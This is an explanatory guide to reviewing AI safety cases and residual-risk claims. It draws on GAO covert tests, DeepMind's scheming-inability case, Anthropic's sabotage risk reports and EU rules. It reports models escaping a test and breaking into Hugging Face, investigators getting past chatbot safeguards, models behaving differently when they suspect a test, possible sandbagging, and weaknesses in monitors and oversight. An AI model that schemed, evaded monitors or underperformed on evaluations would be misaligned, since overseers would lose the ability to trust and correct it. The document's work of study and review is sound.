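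OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the models were doing. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the models have been used. Switching off safeguards to measure a model's abilities is reasonable, but a claim about the released product is then weak evidence about the copies inside the company.

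These disclosures partly answer Stein-Perlman's question about whether controls are always on. Anthropic's August report also has an appendix on monitoring internal use, which covers evaluations of the monitors and their limitations. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The Next Web wrote in mid-August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, though OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face attack later that month. A reviewer would still want each company to provide a dated list of every route to its models and the controls on each route.

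### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested controls on publicly available products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes four covert tests from that spring, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the tests used a scenario about an explosive device, and the other two used one about an attack on the electrical grid.

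All four platforms produced information that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of it was new, but assembling it without the platforms might have taken weeks or months.

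*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives further details from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and would have given up after 24 working hours without a result. They began with prewritten prompts, all of which failed, and then adapted to each platform's answers. A test that used only the prewritten prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

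The failure rate also depends on whether reviewers count single responses or whole exchanges. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and concluded that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate below 1%. GAO judged what the whole exchange had produced, and by that standard ChatGPT failed its only test. GAO's measure is more useful to people at risk from an attack, because an attacker needs only one usable plan.

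GAO reported who attacked, with what effort and on which products, but four tests are far too few to estimate a miss rate. If every platform had the same chance of failing, four failures in four tests would be consistent, at the 95% level, with any failure rate from about 47% to 100%. Nobody can rank the companies from the results, because GAO didn't reveal which platform was which and tested each in only one scenario. The tests also didn't measure false alarms.

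The companies replied that the tested versions are no longer current. This is a fair reason not to assume the results describe today's products, but it doesn't show that the new versions would pass. Showing that would require another test with similar attackers and at least as much time.

### When the model suspects a test

Hiding a test from a model is harder than hiding investigators' identities from companies, as GAO did. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

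A passed test is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Suppose a reviewer initially estimates a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. A model without the tendency always passes, while a model with it passes 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and always when it does. If the model never suspects a test, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 2.2%. If it suspects one 96% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.7%.

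That is a worst case because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as usual. Anthropic separately measured whether the suspicion affected what the model did. Investigators examined the model's internal states in audit transcripts, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little detail on how the behaviour changed or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

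Ivanov noted in a forum post that Apollo Research, an outside tester, cited test awareness as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, partly so they can alter a model's internal state during a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

Bad behaviour is still informative when the model suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the UK AISI scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure,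 even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

How much this matters depends on the control. A blocked network connection stays blocked whether or not the model identifies a possible test, and a filter on users' requests works before the model answers. Tests of trained refusals are more easily distorted, as are tests of monitors that rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. If a developer's argument depends mostly on those controls, the reviewer should ask for separate results for runs with and without signs that the model had identified a possible test.

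## Testing whether the evidence supports the conclusion

In the housing association's test, the smell rule forwarded 490 of 500 messages to the gas emergency service, which met the requirement. The association wants to make the broader claim that its assistant is safe for tenants who report gas leaks. Getting from the test result to that claim takes several steps, and the reviewer has to check each one.

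### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often set out these steps as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. One common format is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The train is safe", an example from *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Evidence is a record of something people observed, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. An invented tree for the repair assistant might contain these claims:

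| Claim | Place in the tree | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not delay the response to gas leaks | Top claim | The four claims below |
| It recognises reports of a smell | Sub-claim | The June test |
| It forwards them within a minute | Sub-claim | Software logs |
| The emergency service acts on what it receives | Sub-claim | A written agreement and a monthly drill |
| A report can go wrong only at these three steps | Side claim | None |

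The last row is the weak point. A tenant may write that the hob is hissing without mentioning a smell, and could then wait three weeks for a visit even if all three sub-claims are true.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build and check such a tree. In many safety cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if all the claims below it are true. This usually requires the developer to add a side claim like the one in the last row and find evidence for it. Until that evidence is found, the side claim stays in the tree to mark the gap.

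The developer and the reviewer also search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. An undercutting defeater weakens the connection between the evidence and the claim. For example, the testers may have written all 500 messages in fluent English. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the case of a tenant who reported a smell in July and waited three weeks.

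The developer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. The association, for example, might repeat the test with messages from tenants who have limited English. The people responsible can accept any remaining doubt as a residual doubt, but they have to state it, examine it and decide that it doesn't change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests monitoring the system in use as one way to manage doubts about surroundings that the developer can't control.

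The wording of a claim can matter a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so the developer should claim that it passed N tests in a row and failed no others.

Another way to find defeaters is to ask a different team to write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. One strong defeater is enough for a counter-case to succeed. A team that works in complete isolation may raise objections that have little to do with the developer's argument, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the developer's own claims and treating each as a possible source of doubt.

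Some engineers score a safety case by counting how many of its known defeaters (doubts about its argument) the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that 18 of 20 are resolved. A developer could easily inflate a score of 10|20 to 90|100 by adding 80 trivial defeaters and resolving them all, while the ten important ones from the original list remain unresolved.

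### Weighing a test result

A test result supports a claim only if the result would be less likely were the claim false. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't hide sabotage from its monitors, and the model fails a test in which it has to hide something. If the claim is true, the model will probably fail, say with probability 0.9. But a model that can hide sabotage might also fail, because its tools were clumsy, the task was unlike real sabotage, or it underperformed on purpose. Suppose the probability of that is 0.6. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

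likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

Bayes' rule gives the effect on a reviewer's belief:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a reviewer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the result raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of only 60%. If a capable model would fail just 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the same result raises the probability to 90%. A sceptic who starts at 20% would reach 27% with the weaker test and 69% with the stronger one.

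To strengthen the test, the developer has to make a capable model less likely to fail it. The developer could provide better tools, reward the model for success, or check that a model known to have the ability passes. Repeating the weak test adds little evidence if the model would fail for the same reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace this approach to the wartime codebreaking of Turing and Good. They usually advise against exact numbers and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, because the comparison itself can expose weak evidence. In their example, engineers have checked the procedure that judges a system's test results, but only on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, that check might have gone equally well whether or not the procedure works on the new version, in which case it would be no evidence that the procedure works there.

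### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its models, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about itself and its surroundings to use that knowledge.
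2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first premise, the need for stealth, by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the second premise, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

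*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so the review was also a trial of Assurance 2.0 by one of its creators.

DeepMind played a limited part. It clarified the intent of the top claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise relied on published documents, whereas METR had much closer contact with Anthropic in its reviews.

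The reviewers first studied the method. Each then read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before any discussion, to avoid groupthink. Together they checked the scope and logic, drew up a model of the system and worked out for themselves the pathways to severe harm. Some then weighed the test results while others looked for counter-examples to the premises. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases.

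At the end, they compared their findings with their first notes, which together already contained many of the main concerns. The structured work mostly turned these suspicions into specific objections that DeepMind could answer. A few early doubts remained unexplored, including that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it tended to. DeepMind researchers have since studied that question. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) reported that Gemini models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal setting, but sometimes did when prompts encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal.

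### The undefined terms

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming because several important terms lacked precise definitions.

| Term | What remained unclear |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | How many deaths or how much damage counts |
| Top human-level stealth | Which people set the standard, and at which tasks |
| Basic situational awareness | What a model must know and how well it must use it |
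| AI model | Whether this includes tools, memory and filters |
| Internal deployment | Whether this means Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |

DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that even without a consensus in society, DeepMind had to state the scale of harm its safety case covered. They used their own definition of severe harm, which was a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

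The scope was also inconsistent. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, while the text mostly discussed harm through scheming and used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad claim deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. That assumption needed strong evidence.

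The safety case also had no clear end date. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie that period to anything measurable. The company had commercial reasons to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe. An assistant that plans well and understands its surroundings is more useful, but it may also be better at scheming.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

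To test the first premise, the reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more, though the report they cite gave "up to £2.3bn" as a possible cost. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

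These cases count against DeepMind's sub-claim that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, which people try harder to detect. But a saboteur needs little stealth if one bad update can do the damage and looks like an ordinary mistake.

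The reviewers also described ways a model's surroundings could supply an ability it lacks. For example, an engineer could include passwords and a network diagram in the prompt, so the model would not have to find them. Software that links many harmless-looking steps could hide their combined effect. An employee could mistakenly give an agent unrestricted internet access in a test environment, and Anthropic has since disclosed incidents that began with such an error.

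For this reason, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. Lacking either one would be enough if the first premise held. But an argument that relies on the model lacking one ability fails if the model's surroundings can supply it.

### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the second premise. They rated the support for a narrow and a broad claim about each ability:

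| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the aware behaviours that DeepMind tested | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests gave useful evidence, because a highly stealthy model should have done better on both. One required the model to cover its tracks after breaking a rule, and the other required it to get forbidden content past an automated filter. A test of long-term rule-breaking was less informative because a model could also fail it through poor planning. The other two measured influence over people or weaknesses in oversight as much as they measured stealth.

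Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Most of the eleven took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory over several days.

DeepMind's tests also mainly covered the language model, which is only one of the eleven components the reviewers themselves identify in the system. The others include memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers.

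The reviewers declined to publish likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. If each of the eleven situational awareness tests had a ratio of 1.5 and all were independent, together they would raise a 50% belief to about 99%, because 1.5¹¹ is roughly 86. Three independent tests would raise it to only 77%, so the number of tests would matter more than any single result.

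The main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to real use. A precise score would not settle either question. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

### The counter-cases

Each of the three counter-cases challenges something DeepMind's argument depends on. In one, the reviewers argue that the tests can't establish that the model lacks the abilities, because it might have deliberately underperformed. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but didn't rule it out. The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm often need failure probabilities around one in a billion, which engineers can't establish by testing behaviour alone. By the rule of three, doing so would take about three billion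 independent tests without a failure. This objection applies to nearly every claim that rests on behavioural tests of an AI model, so it is a reason to demand other kinds of evidence from all developers.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. AI models work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone can read, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

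The last counter-case is that DeepMind offered evidence about the product but not about the organisation. An update can make old test results irrelevant, as CrowdStrike's did. A model with access to the company's software might interfere with the tests. Managers might weaken oversight to save money, and DeepMind named no one with the authority to stop them.

None of the three counter-cases is an argument that severe harm will happen. A reader can accept them all and still think that Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably harmless, but can't rely on this safety case to establish it.

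### A release decision or a research paper?

The reviewers also praised the work's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They found DeepMind unusually open about the paper's weak points. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' published list. But it neither estimated the risks those ten left nor explained why the risks were acceptable, so the reviewers did not treat the ten defeaters as properly accepted residual doubts.

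It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case for any release decision. The model's documentation cited it, but DeepMind's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported in April that the model had already been out for weeks, and the safety case appeared in May. These dates don't settle whether DeepMind used the safety case, because it may have had a draft earlier and the argument was about internal use.

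The seriousness of the criticisms depends on the paper's purpose. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which includes a hazard log, numerical risk targets and an assessment of the remaining risk. The absence of these documents is a serious failing if DeepMind relied on the paper to deploy the model, but not if it intended the paper as research into how to write a safety case. A developer can prevent this confusion by stating which decision a safety case supports.

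### Confirmation bias

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson, the co-author of the STPA handbook. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among Leveson's criticisms of safety cases. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown this bias to be extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this criticism credible, though they reject some others, such as the claim that companies only write safety cases at the end of development.

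Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop safety case regimes for offshore oil and gas in Britain and Australia, answered Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted the danger of confirmation bias but argued that a competent regulator counters it by challenging the company's case. DeepMind's safety case had no such regulator to challenge it, only outsiders who chose to read the published paper.

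Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim and said North Sea data did not support it. But those data start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they can't show whether it reduced accidents. Leveson and Wilkinson both accept that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are rare, and many things besides safety cases affect how many occur. Buhl and colleagues likewise found little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

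A company can also use the bias to its advantage. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking engineers to argue that the system is unsafe and record every doubt, then try to eliminate each one. This method is called eliminative argumentation. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes it as refuting all the reasons why the top claim could be false. It gives engineers a reason to look for problems, but they still have to think of them.

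### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case was supposed to identify such dangers.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, condemned that document. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the document took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

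*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), written by the inquiry's author, gives more detail. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced work on the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. No operators or engineers at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Just counting the unresolved risks would have given a reviewer reason to stop the approval.

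Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommends renaming them "risk cases" to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also recommends making them short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to involve the staff who run the models and handle the monitors' alerts.

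Haddon-Cave also warned against audits that check only whether a company followed its process. A reviewer of an AI safety case could trace one important claim to the test logs, then ask the people who work with the system whether the description in the safety case matches what they see.

### Numbers for confidence

Even a careful argument leaves the question of how confident its readers should be. If every step is deductive and the supporting claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidence in each of them. With 20 claims, each 95% certain, the result is:

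0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is about 82%. A long argument can therefore deserve little confidence even when each claim looks solid. Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the claims share a weakness.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway tested 12 more elaborate proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They changed the proposals' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. They also objected that proponents usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

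*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) agrees that no single measurement can capture confidence, and asks reviewers to consider the positive case, the objections and the remaining doubts separately. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) nevertheless offers a new way to calculate a probability, which it calls "simple, systematic and sound". A sound calculation would answer the complaint about implausible results, but the inputs would still be people's judgements. Such numbers are probably most useful for finding which claim matters most, because a reviewer can lower the confidence in one claim at a time and see how far the overall probability falls.

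### The dispute with safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases for using the name without following enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system goes out of use. The paper finds that work on AI mostly assesses whether a finished model is safe to deploy. It compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

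Feakins and colleagues also find technical mistakes. One published example attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument to explain the connection. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found the same fault in it. Feakins and colleagues also see a danger of "paper safety", in which a company produces a document to confirm a decision it has already made. They think this danger also underlies the criticism from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

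A defender of the current approach could reply that developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this, and expect formal mathematical methods to struggle with such complex systems. Their example of a better safety case has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not that a developer could obtain it.

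Their objection to a proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases is less convincing. They object partly because the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and partly because Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. But the counter-cases against DeepMind served much the same purpose as a separate argument about risk and produced specific objections, so the history of the term is a weak reason to give up a useful check.

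Developers choose what to remove from the training data, how to train the model and which tools to give it, often long before the final tests. A reviewer can ask which of these choices the developer changed because of a hazard it had identified. If it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data or delayed giving the model internet access for that reason, the safety work affected the system. If it can't name any such change, the safety case may be little more than documentation.

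## Checking what risk remains and who bears it

Changing a system to address a hazard rarely removes the hazard completely. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and other people may bear the consequences. The reviewer checks how the developer states the remaining risk, what standard it uses to accept that risk, and who would bear the harm if the estimate is wrong.

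### Rate, severity and confidence

A usable statement of residual risk gives a rate, a severity and a confidence level. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users. Its maker defines serious harm as death or a stay in hospital, estimates one such harm per million users a year, and is 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than two per million. A reader can work out that the maker expects about 50 serious harms a year and can't rule out 100.

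The rate needs a unit. If the average user has 200 conversations a year, one harm per million users a year is the same as one per 200 million conversations, but the second sounds far smaller. Tests before release can't establish a rate this low because, by the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate would take about 600 million conversations without a failure. The company therefore has to look for harm among real users.

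Those counts are uncertain too. If the company finds 50 cases in a year, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 66 a year. If it learns of only one case in ten, it will see about five of those 50, and the plausible range widens to roughly 16 to 117. Even that range assumes the company knows what share of cases it misses.

A review needs to report severity separately, because multiplying it by probability can hide the possibility of a catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A product that kills 100 people every year has the same expected toll, but few people would regard the two as equivalent.

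### Four ways to accept a risk

ISO/IEC let society's values determine the tolerable level of risk. Engineers and regulators turn those values into a decision in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Standard | Test | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Is the risk below a number set in advance? | The number may measure the wrong thing |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would reducing it further cost grossly more than the reduction is worth? | The answer depends on the value placed on a harm |
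| Comparison with benefits | Do the benefits outweigh the risk? | Different people may get the benefits and the harm |
| Comparison with existing products | Is the risk no greater than that of products already in use? | The existing products may be too dangerous |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the first two standards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For a member of the public, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. English courts have held since a 1949 coal-mining case that an employer may forgo a further precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

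For example, the chatbot company could hire a crisis team for $20 million a year and prevent 30 of the 50 serious harms, at about $670,000 each. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. The company would struggle to call the cost disproportionate if the harms are deaths, but it would have a better argument if most of them are short hospital stays.

Some AI developers have set fixed limits of their own. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes one that xAI adopted in August 2025, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher, whose watchdog group tracks such policies, replies that the risk of losing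 control is arguably greater with models that act as agents. The published number at least let outsiders spot the discrepancy. But a lying rate on a benchmark doesn't measure how many people get hurt, and xAI still needs to justify setting the limit at 50%.

A strict limit also puts pressure on the people who make the estimate. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own thresholds.

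Comparing a model with existing products avoids the need to put an absolute number on its risk. AI companies often call the result marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a world that already has other models. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers both absolute and marginal risk. A reviewer needs both, because if five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to the risk from the other four. Small increases also accumulate, so if a developer accepts each new model because it is only 10% riskier than the last, the risk will have more than doubled after eight releases. Comparing every model with the same early one would show the trend.

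A comparison of risks with benefits can look favourable because many people each gain a little. For example, millions of users might save a few minutes a day while 50 people end up in hospital or die. Reviewers can use Hansson's three roles to check whether the people exposed to the risk are also among those who benefit or decide.

### The European requirements

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks so that they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. They must also consider whether the system is likely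 to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. Article 9 sets no numerical limit, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. A general chatbot usually falls outside the duty unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use.

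Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, and the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write down how they will decide whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models, is acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also take into account the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk itself.

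The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, safeguards that people get around, and improvements after the assessment. A company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model. These rules are more specific than Article 9, but a capability tier describes only what the model can do, not how many people are likely to suffer or who they are.

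### Fifty people among 50 million

The chatbot company's rate of one serious harm per million users is an average. Suppose that 5% of its users, perhaps people with a severe mental illness and nobody to turn to, suffer 80% of the harm:

high-risk group: 40 harms / 2.5 million users = 16 per million

everyone else: 10 harms / 47.5 million users ≈ 0.2 per million

A member of the high-risk group faces about 76 times the risk of any other user. If all the harms are deaths, the average risk is right at the British boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. The high-risk group's risk is 16 times that boundary, in the range where an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further precautions become grossly disproportionate.

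Risk may also vary widely within the group. If 25,000 of its members account for 20 of the deaths, their risk is 800 per million, or 1 in 1,250, which is eight times the British limit for intolerable risk. The regulator wrote its limits for industrial hazards and they don't bind a chatbot company, but the calculation shows how one product can be acceptable, barely tolerable and intolerable for different users. A reviewer should therefore ask the company to break down its estimate into as many groups as the data allow.

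The breakdown also shows where a control would help most. Halving the risk for the high-risk group prevents 20 harms a year, while halving it for everyone else prevents five.

An average can also improve without anyone becoming safer. If the company gains another 50 million users who all face the lower risk, the expected number of harms rises from 50 to about 60, but the average falls from 1 to 0.6 per million. The company could then advertise a 40% reduction in risk.

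People who never use the product don't appear in the denominator. If the chatbot encourages a user's delusion and the user attacks a neighbour, the neighbour isn't one of the 50 million. The company may also leave the injury out of its count, so it should report harm to others separately.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has mostly described its residual risk from misalignment in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible".

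| Date | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | The model then under assessment | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". In August it changed the rating, although it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", The Next Web reported. Anthropic made the change because it was uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. Readers who followed only the rating would have missed the April increase, and might have thought the August change meant Anthropic had found that the models had become more dangerous.

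The rating does refer to a definite quantity. As Mowshowitz summarises the August argument, risk means the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models that controls fail to prevent. For the listed pathways, Anthropic breaks each kind of misalignment down into three factors:

risk = chance of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that controls don't prevent

But Anthropic also rates its main claims about these factors in words, so readers must choose numbers for "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" before they can multiply them. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and thinks controls would prevent 60% of the harm, leaving 40%. Multiplying the first and third factors then gives 0.4%. Another reader might choose 10% and 50%, which gives 5%, more than 12 times as much. Both readings are reasonable. The UN's climate panel defines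 "very unlikely" as a probability of up to 10%.

Experts who agree on a phrase can mean different things by it. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who shared responsibility for the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Mowshowitz argues that the first and third factors aren't independent, because if severe misalignment pervades a model and Anthropic hasn't detected it, Anthropic is also unlikely to have mitigated it. Mowshowitz also points out that "low" was the minimum overall rating Anthropic's own argument allowed, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. By that logic, the August change corrected an inconsistency as well as allowing for uncertainty.

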